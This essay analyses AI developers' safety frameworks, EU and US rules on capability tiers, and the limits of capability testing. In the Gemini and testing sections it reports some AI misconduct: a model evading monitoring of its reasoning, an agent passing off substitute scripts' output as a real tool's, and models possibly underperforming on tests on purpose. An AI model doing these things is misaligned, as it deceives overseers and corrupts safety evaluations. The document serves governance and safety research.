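The security levels are recommendations. Google can accept weaker security that it considers adequate, for example because it matches what rivals apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Google lists safeguards against misuse that it "may" use, including safety training, monitoring, account suspensions, identity checks and rewards for people who report flaws. It says it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches a level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond today's frontier. Anthropic's ASL-3 at least specifies which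 attackers its security must stop and how hard it must be for expert testers to get dangerous help.

Google's framework fixes so few safeguards that it has to rely on the quality of the argument, but Google says little about what the safety case adds at a CCL. The considerations it suggests for a misuse safety case, such as how well the safeguards work and how widely it will release the model, are nearly the same as those for the residual risk assessment that a TCL already requires. It doesn't specify a level of confidence or a structure for the safety case, or require an independent reviewer. The safety case could therefore be much harder to pass than the assessment, or the same document could satisfy both, depending on how strict the reviewer is.

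Outsiders can't tell which kind of reviewer Google has. The GovAI researcher complains that the new governance section does not specify who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", but not when it would do so or what they would see. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities.

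### How the lower tier came about

In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt a safety framework. The first version left the choice of safeguards open. Version 2, in February 2025, included exploratory levels for deceptive reasoning.

Version 3 followed in September 2025. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google added the level for harmful manipulation and extended its safety case reviews, which had covered external launches, to large internal deployments of models at the advanced research levels. It also "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest governance.

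Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had only one tier. A model that reached a critical capability level (CCL) needed a safety case, and a model below every CCL counted as acceptable. Google still applied its ordinary safeguards to models below every CCL, but the framework did not require an assessment of their residual risk.

In one sentence of an April 2026 update to their post, Flynn and colleagues say Google added TCLs to help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. The GovAI researcher agrees, calls the change good practice and recommends it to other companies. The sharpened definitions in version 3 probably contributed too, because if Google reserves its CCLs for the worst threats, it needs another category for models that are dangerous but less so. Whether the new tier also makes the step up to a CCL smaller depends on how much the safety case adds.

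For misalignment, the change attached requirements to an existing level. Version 3.0 had two misalignment levels, both "illustrative only" and without any criteria for accepting the risk. The stealth TCL repeats the lower one almost word for word, but Google must now carry out periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches it. The assessments also cover risky uses inside the company. Google can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies.

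The 2026 framework no longer includes the upper misalignment level and does not explain why. That level described a model that could undermine human control even while Google monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. In 2025 Google had no safeguard for such a model and said it was researching the problem. The 2026 framework could cover such a model only through the stealth TCL, which requires no safety case, or through the research CCLs, which measure a different ability.

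At the same time, Google raised the security level for all three kinds of misuse from 2 to 2+. It kept its published reasons almost unchanged, although it had written them to justify the lower level. For example, it still argues that the people a CBRN model would help most are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the third of RAND's attacker levels. That may be true, but it does not explain why level 2 was no longer enough.

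Cyber has no TCL. Google gives no reason and says only that it may add levels for other risks as its analysis develops. Criminals already do significant harm with ordinary hacking tools, so Google may have worried that a level for "significant" cyber harm would cover almost every current model. It may also think the cyber alert threshold gives enough warning. But an alert threshold leads to a response plan that Google can satisfy in several ways, whereas a TCL requires a residual risk assessment before every ordinary external release. The omission is awkward because, on the published record, Gemini models have come close to a cyber CCL more than once.

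### What Google has found in its Gemini models

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's safety tests, and published the results later. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) said launching without one broke promises the company had made to governments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the detail on the model's CBRN tests as moderate, compared with high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Researchers at Google DeepMind also argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

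Google published a separate report on its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro under version 3 of the framework. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical capability level (CCL), according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document. No safety case was required, and Google kept its existing safeguards in place.

Gemini 4 Argon came closer to capability levels in more domains. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the stealth TCL, according to the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

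The word "approaching" matters because Google's framework requires a response plan for a model near a CCL and a safety case, before general release, for a model that has reached one. The summary does not make clear which applied to Argon. It is also hard to see what "approaching" the stealth TCL would mean, because a model reaches that level as soon as Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Thezvi found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

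The report covers much more than the framework requires Google to publish. Google assessed Argon against both CBRN levels and the single cyber level. It included independent outside testing for all three kinds of misuse, and separately measured how well Argon's safeguards recognise dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Argon automated some parts of the work with humans still involved, which fits a model below the acceleration CCL.

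Thezvi welcomes the length but often could not tell what the published scores meant, and says Google kept its account of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. This is a bigger problem for Google than it would be for a company with fixed safeguards, because outsiders can check whether a listed measure exists without much explanation but can't judge an argument without seeing how its parts fit together. Thezvi also objects to the trend towards overall judgements of a model's risk, arguing that they work only in a company with a strong safety culture. Thezvi says the decisions at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have seemed reasonable so far, but that none of them is willing to commit to anything.

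As thezvi reads the report, Argon can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. Google calls this kind of monitoring one of its most effective techniques. A model that could evade it without losing performance would resemble the one described in the upper misalignment level that Google dropped, but the current framework would not require a safety case on that ground.

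Google released Argon in stages, which fits its practice of counting the size of a release as part of the risk. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that the first users were trusted cyber defenders, and that they and Google's own teams received the model without its cyber guardrails. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google made it available to paying subscribers and developers about two weeks later, in mid-October, with new defences against jailbreaks. A fixed list of safeguards for each level would have made it difficult to give the same model to one group with no cyber safeguards and to another with several layers of them.

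Google has since announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which also went first to a small group of defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Carbon is better than Argon at finding security flaws and judging whether attackers could exploit them, and that its safeguards build on Argon's. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the cyber CCL, so a model with stronger cyber skills needs a new assessment before general release and is more likely than Argon to need a safety case.

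## Tiers that the law requires developers to write

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wrote their capability tiers voluntarily. The EU now uses training compute to decide which developers have the fullest duties, and three American states use both compute and revenue. All four then expect those developers to write their own capability thresholds. This spares legislators from defining a dangerous model, but it leaves the most important drafting to the companies the law is meant to constrain. The EU gives them fairly detailed instructions, while the states give very few.

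### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's instructions are in the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the final text, which Zacherl helped to draft as a vice-chair of one of the expert working groups. Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the code must set "appropriate systemic risk tiers" for the systemic risks it has identified in a model. There are three conditions:

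- The developer defines the tiers "in terms of model capabilities". It may add other metrics, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.
- The tiers must be "measurable".
- At least one tier must lie above the current model.

Under the first condition, a developer cannot rely on compute or user numbers alone. Propensities matter most for loss of control, because a model that can evade its overseers is far more worrying if it also tends to try.

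Measure 4.1 sets no unit or minimum precision for the second condition, that tiers be "measurable", although artificialintelligenceact.eu paraphrases the word as "quantifiable". Elsewhere, the code accepts risk estimates as simple as "moderate" or "critical". A developer could probably describe a tier in words, such as significant help for a science graduate building a known weapon, if it also named the tests that would decide whether a model fits.

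The third condition requires developers to keep at least one tier above those their models have reached. If a developer has three tiers for cyberattack and a model reaches the third, the developer has to write a fourth. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, but accepted a similar duty by signing the code.

OpenAI has signed too. Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI needs a further cyber tier in the framework it gives the AI Office. Google has only one capability level for cyberattack and would need a second if a Gemini model reached the first.

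### From tiers to a decision

For each tier, the developer must give a "high-level description" of the safeguards and security it would need once a model reached that tier. This requirement is easy to meet, but OpenAI's placeholder for Critical, which required the company to halt until it had specified safeguards, arguably would not have met it.

The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and justify that method for each risk and for all of them together. If a model carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four independent causes, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A developer that accepts 1% for each cause must still decide whether to accept 3.9% overall, and the code leaves both limits to the developer.

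Every such decision must include a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may have failed to draw out its full abilities, and attackers may get round the safeguards. The code supplies no numbers, but suppose a tier begins at 80 points on some test. If models typically gain 6 points before the next assessment, and outsiders typically get 5 points more out of a model than the developer's own testers do, the developer should act at 69. The third kind of error affects the safeguards instead of the score. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in testing but only 95% once attackers have studied it, five times as many get through.

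A developer may use another acceptance criterion where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks the code names: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Some companies must therefore write tiers they had not chosen to include. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not include manipulation among its three tracked categories.

The code also requires a developer to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers, but it must state its assumptions. For example, it might put the chance of reaching its next cyber tier at 20% by March, 50% by July and 80% by December. An official who read this in January would know to ask for the detailed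 safeguards before spring. A forecast is useful mainly for avoiding what happened at OpenAI, which wrote its standard for Critical in 25 days when it already had the model.

If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, or expects to soon, Measure 4.2 requires it to fix the problem before proceeding. It must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and then repeat the whole assessment. The developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable.

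### What signing the code changes

The code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But according to the code's own text, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

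A developer that does not sign the Code of Practice has no explicit duty to write tiers, because Article 55 requires it only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It must show "alternative adequate means" of doing so, which the Commission then assesses. Meta, which is not on the Commission's list of signatories, is in this position. A non-signatory will probably still write something like tiers, because it would be hard to convince a regulator that a risk is under control without stating which capabilities would prompt stronger safeguards.

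Signing can require a company to add to its existing policy. Cohere signed, but METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's voluntary framework. If Cohere trained a model in the systemic-risk class, it would have to write some.

### Thresholds in the state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a clause that requires a large developer to publish how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In the New York State Senate's text, the clause says these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The word "may" makes tiers optional, so a developer with one threshold for each risk would comply. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lists the tiers without the "may".

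The developer must also describe how it applies safeguards in response to its assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer does not have to assign safeguards to each tier in advance.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits developers more than the clause on thresholds does. It covers three ways a model could cause harm: giving expert-level help with CBRN weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading human control. A framework with no threshold for one of these would have an obvious gap. The definition also covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, so a threshold reached only by models capable of killing thousands could be too high to satisfy the states.

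| | EU Code of Practice (signatories) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Required for four listed risks, with at least one tier above the current model | Thresholds required, several tiers optional |
| Measurable tiers, safety margin and forecast | Required | No requirement |
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public, with redactions |
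| When a developer changes it | The AI Office gets the new version within five business days, with a log of what changed and why | The developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |

Illinois' yearly audit adds no check on where a developer sets its thresholds, because the auditor takes the framework as given.

### The frameworks companies have published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with SB 53. Anthropic describes a tiered system covering cyberattack, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. This includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy no longer lists. Anthropic's description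 does not mention harmful manipulation, for which the EU code also requires tiers.

Anthropic uses the compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and the Responsible Scaling Policy for its own view of best practice, even where that goes further than the law or differs from it. California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework. A promise that appears only in the scaling policy is voluntary, though the general ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies. The affirmative case and pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 were in the scaling policy, which has less legal force.

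OpenAI separated its documents less sharply, because its Frontier Governance Framework, written for the same laws, is based on the Preparedness Framework. A court might therefore be more willing to treat the High and Critical commitments as binding on OpenAI. Even then, the court would have to decide what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework leaves most safeguards optional, so a court might find little in it to enforce. If Google had to comply with the framework under SB 53, the clearest breaches would be procedural, such as releasing a model at a Critical Capability Level without a safety case.

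Developers with less experience can start from a template. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code, and waived its copyright so anyone can reuse it. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the code and does not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework. Copying the sample would make frameworks easier to compare, though a company can copy the wording without having the staff or tests to do what it describes.

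### Tiers that are too high, or that move

The hybrid's most obvious weakness is that a developer can set its tiers so high that no model reaches them. Suppose a company's first cyber tier is the ability to shut down a national power grid without human help. A model that could cripple a hospital network would fall below that tier, so the framework would require nothing of the company. Under the EU code, the company would have to justify the tier to the AI Office, which could object that it was not "appropriate". In California, the company would have to publish the tier, and critics could call it absurd, but no official has to approve it.

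A subtler way for a developer to avoid a tier's duties is to change the tier after defining it. Measure 1.3 of the code lets a signatory update its framework whenever appropriate, without permission, as long as the result is "at least state-of-the-art". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the protection when it argues that developers choose how much risk to accept but that tiers defined beforehand prevent them from adjusting that choice just before a release. The AI Office can still see a self-serving change, and the developer must explain it, which should discourage the most blatant cases.

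The state laws offer weaker protection because a developer can change a threshold before publishing its reasons. It could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. It would have to summarise its risk assessment on the day of release, so attentive readers might notice the change earlier. But New York's text does not make clear whether the old threshold or the new one binds the developer in the meantime.

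When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly". That description is fair, but the law does not stop a company from abandoning a commitment openly, and Anthropic was very open about its own rewrite two months later.

There are good reasons to let developers move their tiers. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a law that froze it would force everyone to keep using a bad test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on this ground, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave the public exposed, so SB 53 lets companies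 design their own practices while the state collects evidence about them. This argument is persuasive only if someone later uses the evidence to tighten the rules.

Tiers from different companies are also hard to compare. If automated research tripled the pace of AI progress for six months, that would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it reached Google's acceleration level would depend on what counts as "substantially" faster. The companies also measure progress differently. The AI Office can compare the signatories' full frameworks, while the public in Europe may see only summaries. American readers get the full documents, except for anything a developer redacts as a trade secret or a security risk. The developer must describe and justify each redaction where it safely can.

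### Enforcing a tier as a promise

The law lets developers write their own rules but makes those rules harder to ignore. Under a purely voluntary policy, a company that skips a promised test risks only embarrassment. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because developers would have to keep the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties".

But a developer that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to promise less. If it promises not to release a model that resists fewer than 95% of attempted jailbreaks, releasing one that scores 94% is a breach, whereas it could defend almost any score if it had promised only to apply appropriate safeguards. California can limit this by expecting more detail, and Ziosi lists how much to expect among the choices still facing the state in November 2026. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and its new office could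 use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough.

Enforcement also requires someone to discover the breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that members of the public cannot sue a developer for breaching its framework.

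California has since started to set up independent audits. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors with standards for their independence. These laws should make breaches easier to find, but auditors will still have little to report if a developer's own framework is vague.

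### Which powers anyone has used

Developers have rewritten their tiers far more often than governments have used their power to object. In 2026 Anthropic replaced most of its remaining safety-level commitments and then revised the new policy several times, while Google added a lower tier and removed its upper misalignment level. Anthropic made its changes in a voluntary policy that it keeps separate from its compliance framework, so those changes are weak evidence of how freely a company would rewrite a document that a state can enforce.

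The European Commission has the strongest power to reject a bad framework. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and it does not appear to have publicly rejected any developer's tiers by early December. That is only four months, and informal pressure on a company might never become public. The Commission may also have too few staff. When it published the code in 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who had led the drafting of the safety chapter urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that it would struggle to recruit enough technical experts at its usual pay and speed.

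The American states have no express power to reject a framework before a developer relies on it. The closest equivalent is a lawsuit. New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document" or breaks its own framework. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so this power cannot have been used yet. Illinois' framework and audit duties start a year later.

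California's framework duty has applied since January 2026, and the closest thing to a test of it is Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI. But the court could find OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, as Bonta claims, without deciding whether the company's High and Critical thresholds were adequate.

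## Whether capability tests can tell one tier from the next

Whether a company or a legislature defines a tier, developers decide whether a model has reached it largely from test scores, and a score never measures exactly what the tier describes. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, but OpenAI tests for this by counting how many prepared break-ins a model completes.

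### From a score to a tier

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company chose tests for its High tier of cyber capability. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. It chose a test for each skill. In professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, a model breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. In a cyber range, it must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, measures consistency. Each test has a pass mark, which OpenAI calls a canary threshold, and a model that passes all three might be High.

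OpenAI's test scores show only that the model might be in a given tier. To conclude more, OpenAI would have to know that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability, that the model had not found the answers somewhere, and that a model able to pass these tests could also attack a company defending itself.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Weak elicitation, a failure to get the best out of a model, makes scores too low. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats test results as a lower bound on ability, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more. Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of solving it at least once in twelve tries. OpenAI scores capture-the-flag challenges on twelve tries, but scores CVE-Bench on single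 tries to measure consistency.

Refusals also lower scores. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking declined to answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which made it look less capable than it was. OpenAI now counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside testers have less control over such problems. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent's behaviour apparently changed, and it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. Its scores on some tests then fell below those of o3, an older model.

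Other errors make scores too high. A model that can browse the web may find an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 43% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, just above the median of 42% among 19 PhD scientists. After OpenAI did more to remove this kind of contamination, o3 scored below the median. A model can also fake a result. When ChatGPT agent could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. SecureBio noticed the substitution, but an automated grader might have missed it.

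A test can also be a poor proxy for the real task. OpenAI concedes that capture-the-flag challenges follow paths their designers planned, that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that its cyber range has no defenders to interrupt an attack. The range is also tidier than a network people have used for years, which makes the way in easier to find.

Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). On a similar set of 350 virology questions that OpenAI used, even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score.

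Replacement tests are often small, which makes their results noisy. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions, and it answered four correctly. If those ten are a random sample of such questions, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The usual calculation can understate this uncertainty, as OpenAI acknowledges, because it accounts for chance variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

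Noise of this size matters when a model is near the boundary between tiers. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so if it tested both models this way, they differed by about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's leaders also weighed other evidence, including the cyber range, so this gap may not have decided the classification.

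A model may recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose. This undermines a finding that the model is safe far more than a finding that it is dangerous, because a model can deliberately fail to write an exploit but can't write a working one without having the ability.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a tier means showing with stated confidence that a model is below it, and ruling in means showing that the model has reached it. Suppose a tier begins at T, and the evidence puts the model's capability between L and U. The developer can then

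- rule the tier out if U < T
- rule it in if L ≥ T
- do neither if L < T ≤ U.

Failure on a test that is easier than the real task lowers the upper bound, U, provided the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. Success on a test as hard as the real task raises the lower bound, L, even if elicitation was weak. Passing an easy test does little to either bound. OpenAI describes excellent results on all three of its cyber tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for its High tier.

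Once models began to pass the quick, easy tests, developers could no longer use those tests to show that a model was below a given tier, but they also had little evidence that it had reached that tier. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It says that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was substantially uncertain whether they had passed them.

### Designations made as a precaution

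Developers that can't tell whether a model has reached a higher tier have mostly applied that tier's safeguards anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without determining that the model needed them. It had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, though it did rule out the need for anything stronger. Anthropic added that it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and that starting early let it refine them before they were essential.

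OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, treating it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been close to High, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small gains could take a model over the threshold. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and they rated its average success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. But they also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

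The third case came on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It was the first to pass all three canary thresholds, though it left some of the cyber range scenarios unsolved. OpenAI again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted that qualification the same day when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

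A precautionary designation is a sensible response to doubt when the safeguards are manageable and the possible harm is enormous. But it makes the tier less informative, because "treated as High" can describe a model well above the boundary or one somewhat below it. This weakens the tier as a public warning, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. A developer can also drop the cautious wording without a new kind of evidence. In the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later biology model, OpenAI wrote simply that its evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical.

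Models have not always been placed in the higher tier when there was doubt. It was hard to establish objectively that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the first research-automation threshold. Anthropic produced a sabotage report as an extra precaution but did not assign the model to the higher tier.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to measure how much a model improves people's performance. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 participants.

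The participants, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training, but no one taught them the work. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' safety classifiers were off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

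The five tasks imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

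The AI group did better on several other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for the DNA work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

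So few participants completed the core tasks that the main result is weak evidence in either direction. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI help lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

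The trial may understate what a determined attacker could do. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But the trial may also have made the task easier than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. METR, which published the reflections of a researcher who helped lead the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

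Even so, several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial also gave later researchers a baseline for how well novices do unaided, which had been a major point of disagreement.

The trial's results cannot show whether Anthropic's precaution was necessary, although participants had access to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under ASL-3 a month before the trial began. Anthropic's threshold was "significant" help for people with a basic technical background. The interval runs from slight hindrance to 2.6 times the success rate, so it includes both clearly significant help and no help at all.

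### How far apart the boundaries must be

An illustration shows how little such a result can do to place a model on a ladder. No company defines its tiers this way, but suppose the boundaries were at 1, 1.5 and 2.5 times the unaided success rate. A lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a ratio scale, fits the trial's interval if its centre is

√(0.74 × 2.62) ≈ 1.39

and the standard deviation of its logarithm is

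(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.32.

About 85% of the fitted curve's probability lies above 1, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report. The table also shows what would happen if further evidence halved the standard deviation without changing the centre.

| Illustrative tier | Probability from the trial | Probability with half the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (no help) | 15% | 2% |
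| 1 to 1.5 times | 44% | 66% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 times | 37% | 32% |
| Above 2.5 times | 3.5% | Under 0.1% |

The trial comes close to ruling out the top tier, but it cannot distinguish between the middle two. Quadrupling the number of participants would normally halve the uncertainty, but the answer would still be unclear. To be 95% confident that the effect was below 1.5, the researchers would need about fifty times as much data, or nearly 8,000 people. That estimate is optimistic, because part of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, and recruiting more people to do the same five tasks would not reduce it.

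The choice of test can matter more than the number of participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI models on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with models were about 4.2 times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). On the illustrative ladder, a company with only this result would have placed the models firmly in the top tier, which the laboratory trial nearly ruled out. The two studies measured different things, and the laboratory trial is closer to the real threat.

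The general rule is simple. Let the boundaries be a distance s apart, and suppose the tests cannot place a model that lies within w of a boundary. Each boundary then has an uncertain band 2w wide. If models are spread evenly along the scale, the share that nobody can place is

2w ÷ s, up to a maximum of 1.

If boundaries are 20 points apart and the tests are accurate to within 5 points, half of the possible scores are too close to a boundary to place a model in a tier with confidence. Adding a boundary midway between each pair reduces the spacing to 10 points, and then no model can be placed with confidence.

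The trial's scale is a ratio scale, so distances on it are measured in natural logarithms. The half-width of the interval is about 0.63, and the boundaries at 1.5 and 2.5 are about 0.51 apart. The full interval is therefore about 2.5 times as wide as the gap between boundaries (2w ÷ s ≈ 2.5), which leaves every model's tier in doubt. Placing even half of the models would require boundaries that differ by a factor of about 12.5. For example, one tier might begin where a model doubles a novice's chance of success, and the next where it multiplies that chance by 25.

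### What a safety margin can do

A developer that acts at the lower edge of the uncertain band, T − w, will not miss a model that has really reached T, but it will also apply the stricter safeguards to some models that have not. With a boundary at 80 and an error of up to 5 points, the developer acts at 75, so a model whose true level is 71 could score 76 and get the stricter safeguards. It may then refuse users' legitimate scientific questions.

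OpenAI used a margin of this kind in its preparations before it applied one to a model. Before GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It still judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High but expected models to reach that level soon. Preparing this way is less burdensome than treating every model as High, and it gives engineers time to build the safeguards.

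To set a margin, a developer must know how large the error is. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold margin failed on this point because the company had set it in effective compute, while its tests produced scores. To convert compute into points, Anthropic needed to know how fast scores rise with compute. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so the tests would have to trigger about 10 points below the danger level if scores rose by 4 points per doubling, and 26 points below if they rose by 10. Anthropic had only rough predictions. It saw little risk in relying on them while capabilities rose smoothly, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. If a capability appeared suddenly, past scores would not give a reliable rate.

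In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. More time for elicitation makes each score more accurate and reduces w. But the longer interval also gives models twice as long to improve between tests, so the margin for growth has to double. Google's alert thresholds involve the same trade-off. A longer interval helps only if the gain in accuracy exceeds the extra growth, which it may not when models improve quickly.

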